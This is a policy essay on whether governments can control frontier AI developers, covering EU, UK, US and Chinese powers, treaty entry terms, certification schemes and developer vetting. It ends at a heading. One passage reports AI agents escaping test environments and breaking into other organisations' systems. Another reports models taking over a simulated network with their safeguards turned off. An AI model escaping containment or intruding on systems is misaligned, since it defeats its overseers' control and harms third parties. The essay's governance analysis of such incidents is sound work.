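The EU is in almost the opposite position from China. It has clear, public legal powers over frontier models, but the companies that build most of them are based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

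The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and gain access to the model itself. None of the other three governments has such a complete legal right to information about frontier models.

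The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so a developer that trained a model and kept it for internal research could argue that the Commission had no authority over it. The Act also excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Commission may soon find out how far the research exclusion goes. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and some lawyers argued that the exclusion exempted such tests from the Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic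 over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If the Commission can make the companies change how they run tests in the United States, its score for legal power should rise considerably. If the exclusion applies, the Commission's authority will cover little more than the models that Europeans can buy or use.

European authorities have often heavily fined American technology companies. The Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 for restricting makers of Android phones, and Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. These fines are strong evidence that European authorities are willing to confront powerful companies, but weaker evidence that the Commission could stop a breach in time. The Commission took more than three years after opening the Android case to impose the fine, while a developer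 can finish a large training run in months.

National regulators have sometimes moved faster. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. But it could have stayed out of Italy and kept its other markets.

A developer can escape European authority in the same way by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a new model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Exclusion can therefore cost a developer, at most, what it expects to earn in Europe. That threat may be enough to secure better documentation or a delayed launch, but it would probably not persuade a company to abandon a model that it expected would put it far ahead of its rivals worldwide.

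The Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, who handled everything from research policy to enforcement. It can hire outside experts, but it would need many more specialists to examine several frontier developers at once. Europe has also had problems with industry influence. In late 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models, which Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied against. The final Act kept the rules, so this attempt at capture only partly succeeded, but it suggests that European governments may be more cautious about restricting a European company than an American one.

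### The United Kingdom: expertise without compulsion

Britain has shown that a government can understand frontier models without having much power over them. On 1 December 2026 its AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every completed attempt. Few governments could have run this test, because the institute had deep enough access to turn the models' safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do, and the staff to build a demanding test and interpret the results.

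That access depends on developers' consent, because no British law requires them to hand over a frontier model before release or to follow the institute's advice. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating. The US government might also be able to end the cooperation if its unpublished framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026).

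British ministers have general powers that could affect AI companies. They can block takeovers of British AI firms under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but the Act does not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue for failing to protect users from illegal content. In January 2026 it investigated the social network X after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature within days. Several other governments were also acting against X, so the change cannot be credited to Ofcom alone, and restricting one feature was a much smaller concession than giving up a model.

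Britain would therefore score well for expertise but poorly for legal power. The institute might be able to explain exactly why a training run was dangerous, but it could not stop the run.

### Control can serve restraint or advantage

In 2026 the US government tried to direct Anthropic in opposite directions. In February it pressed the company to remove limits on how the armed forces could use its models, and in June it made the company withdraw two models from use. Anthropic opposed the first demand and plainly had not planned the second, so both would count as evidence of control in a test based only on burdensome orders. But the February demand was for fewer restrictions, and a safety agreement might require more.

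Even the June directive is hard to classify as either restraint or an attempt to gain an advantage. It responded to fears about hacking, but its wording barred foreign nationals, and the Foundation for American Innovation reported that GPT-5.6 at first went only to a small group of American companies. A government could issue the same order to limit a dangerous model to trusted defenders or to keep a powerful model from foreigners while domestic companies use it.

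Other American policies are more clearly aimed at gaining an advantage. Three days after the June order, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September, a week after the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Trump said of working with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" Rugaber and colleagues also report that Trump described AI as a race with no second place. A president with those aims might use strong control over developers to speed up their work.

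China's powers can also serve either purpose. Its government can halt a company's stock market launch, so it could also halt a training run. But Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a developer could hardly refuse an order to build a model for such work. Limits on travel and exports could keep a developer within reach of an agreement or keep its knowledge from rivals.

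The earlier worked example used compliance rates of 95% under willing and able governments, 20% under unwilling and able ones, and 50% under unable ones. At those rates, if new evidence raises the chance that a government is able from 50% to 90%, expected compliance rises from 72.5% to 90.5% when the government is willing but falls from 35% to 23% when it is unwilling.

Members who did not know whether the government was willing would have to weigh a gain of 18 percentage points against a loss of 12. These balance when the chance that the government is willing is 40%, so evidence of control should reassure the other members if the chance is higher and worry them if it is lower. The exact threshold depends on the assumed numbers, but one exists whenever an unwilling government can make its developers behave worse than they would on their own.

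When a government has made a developer do something costly, assessors can record the order's purpose as well as its effect. They could note whether the order slowed a dangerous activity, whether it applied equally to the government's own agencies, and whether it gave the government an advantage over rivals. An order that restrained the government's own military or intelligence services would be especially informative, because a government seeking an advantage would have little reason to issue it.

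### How the four governments compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the public record up to early December 2026. They apply to frontier developers as a group, so the result for a single decision or company could differ.

| Question | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have legal power? | **Partial.** It can use export and procurement law, but has no federal licensing law | **Strong** over public services in China, unclear over training and internal use | **Strong** over models on the European market, disputed over research | **Weak.** It has no dedicated AI law |
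| Can it see what developers do? | **Partial.** Federal review is voluntary and comes before release | **Unclear.** Companies register services, but little is public about unreleased models | **Partial.** It has broad rights to information, except about research | **Partial.** Developers choose what to share |
| Does it have expert staff? | **Strong**, especially on cyber risks | **Unclear** | **Partial.** Its office is small for the task | **Strong** |
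| Has it made developers do something costly? | **Strong.** Anthropic took two models offline | **Strong** with technology companies, less proven with frontier AI | **Strong** with technology companies, untested under the AI Act | **Weak.** X restricted one Grok feature |
| Can it prevent escape and capture? | Escape is hard, but industry influence is a serious risk | Escape is hard, but officials want national companies to succeed | Developers can withhold models from Europe | Google can move work abroad |
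| What has it used its control for? | Both restraint and national advantage | Mainly political control and national advantage | Mainly consumer protection, privacy and competition | Mainly testing and online safety |

The second row describes the most serious problem for an agreement that covers training or internal use. No government in the table has shown publicly that it could discover a model that a developer had trained and kept secret. The United States and China may have the power to stop such a project once they know about it, but for now they would probably have to learn of it from the developer, an employee or an intelligence service.

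## Setting entry terms for willing but weak governments

An agreement that required governments to pass the control test in full would exclude all four governments, including the two whose participation matters most. Members therefore need terms for a government that wants to comply but cannot direct the companies it hosts. They can refuse it, admit it fully, admit it in stages, or admit it with help. The choice depends largely on what the state hosts, because a government with no frontier developer and no large data centres would have few commitments it could break.

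### Four choices

If the other members refuse to admit a weak government, they do not have to rely on its promises. They also withhold benefits, such as easier access to AI chips, that a developer could use to break the rules. But refusal does not stop the developer, and it may leave members with less information. It makes the most sense when a state hosts only data centres and cannot get inspectors into them, because other members may be able to limit the state's supply of new chips.

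Full admission secures a government's cooperation immediately. Its officials can also cite a treaty obligation when they ask their legislature for stronger powers. But its developers may get the benefits of membership before anyone can control them. Full admission suits a state that has no developers or large data centres, because it can easily keep a promise not to host a prohibited training run. If a company later wants to build a large data centre there, members should test the government's control before construction starts.

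Members can also admit a government in stages, adding duties and benefits together. In the first stage, the government might report incidents and let inspectors in, and receive safety research in return. It might gain freer trade in chips after showing that it can license training runs, and a vote after enforcing a limit on them. Each stage would test the government's control over its developers on something less dangerous than the next stage would. This approach suits a state that hosts a frontier developer and is too important to refuse.

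The main drawback is that the developer can keep training without limits during the early stages. If sales of AI computing power kept doubling every nine months, they would grow sixteenfold during a three-year first stage. Each stage therefore needs a deadline by which the government must make progress or lose benefits.

Outside help works best when a government's weakness is a lack of skills or staff. After ICAO's auditors found serious problems with aviation oversight in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved the safety concern. An AI agreement could also send specialists to count chips and check how a data centre uses them. But foreign specialists could not make a court uphold an order against a powerful developer, or persuade ministers to issue one.

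| | Hosts a frontier developer | Hosts only data centres | Hosts neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Rarely, because the developer would carry on outside the agreement | If inspectors cannot get in | Rarely, because refusal would protect members from very little |
| Admit fully | Only after it passes the control test | If inspectors can already check the sites | **Usually** |
| Admit in stages | **Usually** | If the owners resist inspection but the government is gaining control | If a company plans a large data centre |
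| Admit with help | Alongside stages, mainly to find out what the developer is doing | **Usually** | For basic reporting and trade checks |

### Certifying states and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for judging governments' control over AI companies. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, but not companies or individual AI projects. The proposal draws on the aviation and finance reviews described earlier and a similar scheme for shipping. It covers civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

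The IAIO would check whether a state had put international standards into its own law and whether it could reliably enforce them. As one possible set of standards, Trager and colleagues suggest that governments issue three kinds of licence:

- **For models:** a developer would need a licence to train and release a model above a certain size, such as 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. It would tell the regulator beforehand about its data, training methods and hardware.
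- **For developers:** a company that trains large models would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed earlier rules.
- **For data centres:** an operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for them, report large training runs, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

Certification would matter because of trade. Certified states would ban imports of products that contained or were made with AI from an uncertified state. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states. A carmaker that used an uncertified state's model to design its cars could not sell them in certified states. It would therefore have a reason to switch to another AI model, and the developer would have a reason to ask its government for stronger oversight.

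The developer would push harder if more markets took part. Suppose it earned $10 billion a year and the oversight needed for certification would cost it $1 billion. It would gain from accepting oversight if certified states provided $7 billion of its revenue, but would do better to give up those markets if they provided only $500 million. Trade pressure would therefore be weak at first unless the founding members included some large economies. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the regime could begin with just a few major players.

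States could also make these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments that want to punish a violator usually each have to find the political will to act, and each is tempted to leave the job to the others. If the bans were already in national law, a government would have to change that law to avoid enforcing them. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one important market left, others might follow, and the system could become much weaker or collapse.

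### Why the proposal certifies states

Leaving companies to national regulators helps protect developers' secrets. International inspectors would have to learn a great deal about how the most advanced developers build their models, and that knowledge could leak to rivals. A national regulator can inspect the company and show the IAIO only how that oversight works. National regulators can also respond faster than an international body that has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, and governments can fit the standards to their own legal systems.

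This design relies on an ability that weak governments lack, so Trager and colleagues propose monitoring as a service. At a state's request, the IAIO would inspect companies in that state, and the state would impose any penalties. The state would not have to pay to build its own technical agency and keep it up to date. But to be certified, it would have to show a credible link between the inspectors' findings and its authorities' response.

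The service would therefore help most in states that host data centres and have working courts but few AI experts. It would help less in states with frontier developers, because those states would be the most reluctant to let international staff see their developers' secrets, and their main weakness may be political.

### Objections and later work

Trager and colleagues support their case with results from similar systems. Worldwide airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft also improved enormously in that time. Trager and colleagues also cite wider compliance with FATF's recommendations, but governments improved their laws far more than their results. An IAIO that gave too much weight to laws could certify many governments that had little control.

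Trade bans may also be harder to apply to AI than to physical goods. Murphy (2026) reports that bans on importing goods made with forced labour have caused major shifts in supply chains. Customs officers can hold such goods at a port, but a customer who uses a foreign AI model over the internet brings nothing through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that no single regulator can see AI services crossing borders, but that governments could by working together. A small group of certified states might therefore struggle to enforce an import ban until more countries joined.

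Some researchers doubt that access to one market can change how a company behaves elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full safety documents only to its European customers. Others reply that many European safety rules apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be expensive. Certifying whole states would partly avoid this problem, because the ban would apply to the state where a developer worked, and a developer in an uncertified state could not regain its lost markets with better paperwork.

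*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that states' legal authority no longer matches where power over frontier AI lies. Trager and colleagues could answer that a government without real control should fail certification. But if the United States failed, other members would have to ban products made with American AI, and many of their companies depend on it. Those members would be strongly tempted to certify the United States anyway.

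*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that international governance is inadequate and proposes private bodies to oversee developers. Developers that met a body's standards would receive legal protection, which the body could withdraw if they stopped complying. This might suit a government with few experts. But the government would still have to decide which bodies to trust, so a weak one could approve a body that served the developers.

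*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a less ambitious route in which governments could agree on common rules, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and review one another's performance without a formal treaty. This would be a reasonable start for states that host only data centres, since it requires nothing of a frontier developer's managers.

### Requiring a law, and its use, before entry

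Trager and colleagues would require a state to have laws and the capacity to enforce them. Members could get firmer evidence by requiring a government to pass a binding law and enforce it at least once before it joins. An ordinary costly signal mainly shows what a government wants. A law that restricts developers also shows something about the government's power, because the companies can lobby legislators, challenge the law in court and threaten to leave. A government that overcomes this resistance has shown that it can prevail over the companies at least once.

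Suppose a willing government has a 50% chance of being able to control its developers. If 90% of able governments and 60% of unable ones can pass the law, passing it raises that chance to only 60%. Suppose also that 80% of able governments and 10% of unable ones can both pass the law and enforce it against a developer that resists. A government that has done both then has about an 89% chance of being able, so most of the evidence comes from enforcing the law.

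If members require only a law, they may admit a government that does not enforce it for years. Australia made it a crime to bribe foreign officials in 1999, as the OECD convention required, but brought its first prosecution only in 2011. If the convention had also required one prosecution before entry, Australia would have had to wait more than eleven years to join, unless the requirement had pushed it to act sooner. That wait would have kept out a government that may have been willing to cooperate.

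A similar gap has already appeared in AI law. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a large developer. The delay gives companies time to adapt, so it isn't evidence of bad faith. But until South Korea enforces the law against a company that objects, other governments will learn little from it about how much control the country has over companies.

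Many governments could not meet even the first half of the condition. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The EU has not yet used its new powers against a frontier developer.

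Some assessors already look for enforcement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for rating governments. To reach the top two tiers for rules on AI agents, a government must have taken regulatory action. The criteria for cross-border work also count joint investigations and decisions against foreign AI companies since 2024.

The condition reveals much less about a state without developers. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting duties on AI companies that are among the most demanding in Schwab and colleagues' sample, but neither hosts a frontier developer that could threaten to move its headquarters. Their laws may be useful and sincerely meant, but passing them would not show that either government could control such a company. For a state that hosts only data centres, members should look for a law that the data centres' owners opposed.

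Members would also have to decide what counts as enforcement. If every developer obeys the law, the government has no violation to punish, and it would be perverse to exclude it from the agreement for that reason. It could instead use a power that doesn't depend on a violation, such as ordering a developer to hand over records of its unreleased models or to let inspectors in. Members should give the government little credit for such an order if the developer had already offered the records or access.

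A government that limits its developers' training runs before other countries do may put them at a disadvantage. Governments were similarly reluctant to restrain their own fishermen while foreign boats kept fishing. The government could pass a law that applied the limit only once the agreement took effect, but then it could not enforce the limit before joining. A workable compromise would require it to bring its inspection and reporting powers into force at once and use them before entry. It could then show some of its control over developers without making them limit their training runs before their foreign competitors do.

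### Duties on states in a draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how a treaty could make states responsible for private developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published the draft in November 2025. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require international approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

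The draft puts almost every duty on governments. Each would promise not to carry out a prohibited training run or let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. Within 120 days, it would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a facility open to monitoring. It would also need an agency that kept in touch with AI researchers and could punish prohibited research, and would have to change its laws if necessary.

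A developer's work may cross several borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Under the draft, if the project involved prohibited research, each government would have to stop the part in its territory. A weak government could therefore break the agreement even if its companies did only a small part of the work, but the other two governments might still be able to stop the project.

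The draft lets governments join without first testing whether they can do all this. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997 and implemented through a 1998 law. Ratifying first worked for chemicals, but a developer could complete several large training runs in the time it took to pass a similar law for AI. If members required governments to pass the law and set up the agency before joining, they would learn earlier which ones could not do so.

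The draft reduces how much members depend on each government. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present at a training facility and approve any run between the two limits. Monitors would also check how the chips in large clusters were used, and parties could request inspections of suspected secret sites. These checks could make up for a shortage of experts in a state that hosted only data centres. But if inspectors found a prohibited run, the host government would still have to stop it, unless other states imposed sanctions or, as a last resort, took action themselves.

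Some of the draft's rules resemble admission in stages. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but they would need the consent of the United States and China to buy chipmaking machines. Those two countries would consider whether the buyer might leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then withdraws. A weak government could create the same danger without meaning to, if a developer it could not control used the new chips.

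They also suggest reaching the full agreement in steps. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept verified limits. Members could follow the same order with a single weak government, asking it to report training runs before asking it to stop any.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A fixed term would also help with weak governments, because members could reassess them before renewing. But developers that expected the limits to lapse could use the last months to prepare for much larger training runs, so members would need to watch weak governments most closely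 near the end of the term.

Finke also warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to meet the conditions for relaxation, regardless of what those conditions were meant to achieve. The same could happen with staged admission. If a government moved up a stage after a year without reported incidents, its developer would have a reason to hide incidents. Members should base promotion on evidence that neither the government nor the developer can easily produce by staying silent, such as inspection results.

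### How easily developers and computers could move

If members refuse to admit a weak government, prohibited work might continue in its territory or move there from member states. No frontier developer has yet had to choose between obeying an international limit and leaving, so the evidence on whether one would move is indirect and concerns how quickly it could obtain the buildings, people and chips it would need.

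A country outside the agreement might not need long to build a data centre. According to Finke, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt centre should take twelve. Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice in case an outside country starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice. Under their rule, if members gave notice when a rival started building and it finished in four months, they could still be bound by the limits for another eight.

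A developer could also move its most important staff fairly easily. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom only a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. A host state could restrict their travel, but many democracies would find that hard to justify.

Chips would be a greater obstacle, at least for the largest models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to carry out 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the most their draft allows. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days. Those 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16. California's law sets its threshold for frontier models a hundred times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Reaching it in about four months would take 10,000 chips, which would cost more than $300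 million.

These numbers also affect whether anyone would notice a run that exceeds them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A developer could therefore hide a run just above the draft's limit more easily than one at California's threshold. This difference may not last, because on past trends the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years.

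Members could try to keep chips out of states they had refused. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced machines for producing them. But smuggling has already happened on a large scale. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chips smuggled into China alone would fill 66 clusters, each equivalent to 10,000 H100s. Governments also want to sell chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes an American policy that tightens control of advanced chips while encouraging companies to export complete packages of AI technology.

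Refusing a state entry is safest when it has few chips and members control its supply. Refusal is riskier when the state already hosts 10,000 or more chips, because a ban on new sales would leave those chips in place, outside the agreement. Members would usually do better to admit such a state and help it, on condition that inspectors can enter its data centres before any new chips arrive. If the government can't get the data centres' owners to agree, members could offer the owners new chips in return for access, and refuse the state only if that fails.

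Refusing a state with a frontier developer would be much riskier, since the company would already have the staff, chips and experience it needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere might reach the same level within a couple of years. Members could use that time to bring in weaker governments in stages, beginning with those whose developers were closest to the frontier.

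## Vetting the developers themselves

Members that admit a weak government in stages still depend on it for much of what they know about its developer. Direct vetting reduces that dependence. States remain the only members, but an international body checks each frontier developer, which must pass before it can train large models or sell them in member states. Vetting can also produce evidence of the company's own intentions, which a government's application cannot.

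### Two approvals to mine the seabed

Deep-sea mining already works this way. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state owns the seabed beyond national waters. To explore or mine it, a private company needs sponsorship from a state that has joined the Convention and a contract from the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which manages this part of the seabed. The ISA checks the company's finances, technical ability and performance under earlier contracts. The company only has to give a written assurance of good faith about its intentions, which is as easy to give as a government's promise to comply.

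The ISA and the sponsoring state share supervision. *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019) sets out the main provisions, under which the ISA exercises the control needed to secure compliance and states must ensure that their companies follow the rules. In 2010 the ISA asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), what the states' duty involves. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, had prompted the question because it wanted to sponsor a company but feared liabilities it could not afford.

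The judges answered unanimously in the tribunal's first advisory opinion, according to ASIL's *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) describes the sponsor's duty as one of "due diligence". A sponsor must do its utmost to make the company comply, including by passing laws, monitoring the company and enforcing the rules, but it does not have to succeed every time. It is not liable for damage the company causes if it has taken reasonably appropriate measures within its legal system. Riskier activities require more effort, and measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate as scientific knowledge improves.

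Under that standard, a government that did everything it reasonably could to stop a prohibited training run would not have broken an AI agreement, even if the run went ahead. This is fair to willing but weak governments, though it gives the other members little protection.

The Chamber also held that the general duties apply equally to rich and poor sponsors, although some specific duties, such as taking precautions, can depend on a state's capabilities. The judges warned that a lower standard for poorer states could lead companies from rich countries to set up subsidiaries there to get lighter regulation, spreading sponsoring states "of convenience". Staged admission could create the same problem for AI. If a weak government only had to report incidents during its first three years, a developer might move there to avoid limits on training. Members could prevent this by letting the government's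 duties grow in stages but holding every developer to the same rules from the start.

### The company that found another route

The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, shows how a firm can pass direct vetting and then bypass it. Its subsidiary Nauru Ocean Resources received an ISA contract in 2011 with Nauru as sponsor, and another subsidiary explores under Tonga's sponsorship. The Convention requires a second sponsor if another state or its citizens effectively control a company. Applied to AI, that rule would require both Britain and the United States to sponsor Google DeepMind. But Nauru alone sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources, which is Canadian-owned, so the rule has done little to involve the parent company's government.

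In March 2025, while the ISA was still negotiating rules for commercial mining, The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead. The United States has never joined the Convention, and a 1980 law allows it to license mining in international waters. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up these permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied five days later. The company argued that the ISA had failed to adopt its rules on time and that American law offered a lawful alternative. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) describes the American policy as a way for companies to bypass UN protections.

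In August 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published The Metals Company's combined application for exploration and commercial mining (The Metals Company, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) reported in September that the government planned to start issuing permits within months. Later that month two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company without releasing the relevant documents, including information on whether the company qualified for a licence (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Deep Sea Mining Campaign also asked the government to reject the company's application (Lowrey,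 *We told the US government to reject TMC's deep sea mining application*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

Nauru and Tonga could do little to prevent this, because they sponsor the subsidiaries that hold the ISA contracts, and a different subsidiary filed the American application. Nauru also had a financial interest in the company's success and signed a revised sponsorship agreement with it in June 2025. An AI agreement could address the subsidiary problem by vetting a developer's whole corporate group and counting a breach by any part against the rest. It could not easily stop a powerful non-member from offering developers an easier route. If the United States stayed out and did this, vetting would bind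 only the developers that chose to accept it.

### Making the state answer for the company

Space law puts more responsibility on states, and no international body vets the companies. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state.

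Supervision can fail even in a country with experienced regulators. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to authorise four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them from India anyway in January 2018. The commission later fined it $900,000, but could not bring the satellites back. Likewise, a government could not recall a model's weights after a developer had published them abroad.

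Holding a state responsible for results could itself work as a screen. Suppose membership is worth $2 billion to a government, and a breach by its developer would cost it $10 billion. At the breach rates in the earlier worked example, a willing and able government's developer breaks the rules 5% of the time, so the government expects to pay $500 million and joins. A government that cannot control its developer expects to pay $5 billion and stays out. An unwilling but able government expects to pay $8 billion and also stays out, unless it expects to gain more than $6 billion from cheating.

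The screen works only if governments believe they will have to pay. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. Members would find it much harder to collect billions from the United States or China. Strict responsibility would also keep out the willing but weak governments that direct vetting is supposed to help. For those governments, members could use the seabed standard of diligence and rely more on their own inspectors.

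### What would reveal a developer's intentions

An assessor would want evidence that a developer cannot easily produce just for the assessment. Anthropic is a useful example because it has published unusually detailed information about how it governs itself, though this does not make its intentions better or worse than those of other developers.

Vetting a developer includes establishing who can overrule its chief executive. Formal power to do so may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the directors, and its members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. A company owned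 by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The power to choose directors also may not include the power to stop a training run. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty, and the chief executive could break a tie. An assessor should therefore ask for cases in which someone stopped or delayed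 a project that the chief executive wanted.

Ownership affects how much pressure a company faces to keep going. Anthropic's filing created five classes of stock, only one of them for sale to the public (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so new shareholders cannot easily remove its leaders. But Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue had grown 45% in three months, so it may be able to afford this, but a long pause would make that much harder. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to survive a short pause.

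Spending on safety is harder to interpret, because a company can relabel ordinary product work as safety research. Promises are even weaker evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling very capable AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised amount. Assessors could ask for records of how the company used its computing power and look for safety work that delayed a product or made it less profitable.

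A company's conduct when it had something to lose is better evidence. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, although the Pentagon's response threatened several billion dollars of its revenue. Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). An assessor should ask for documents showing what the company expected to lose each time, since he has an obvious reason to remember such decisions favourably.

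Companies differ in how much they let outsiders see. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions. METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that wanted only flattering reviews probably would not have accepted this arrangement.

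However, Anthropic chose the reviewers and could remove confidential information from what they published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether they mattered to its conclusions. Under an international agreement, an international body should choose the inspectors, and the developer should not be able to edit their reports to that body.

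### When consent to inspection is informative

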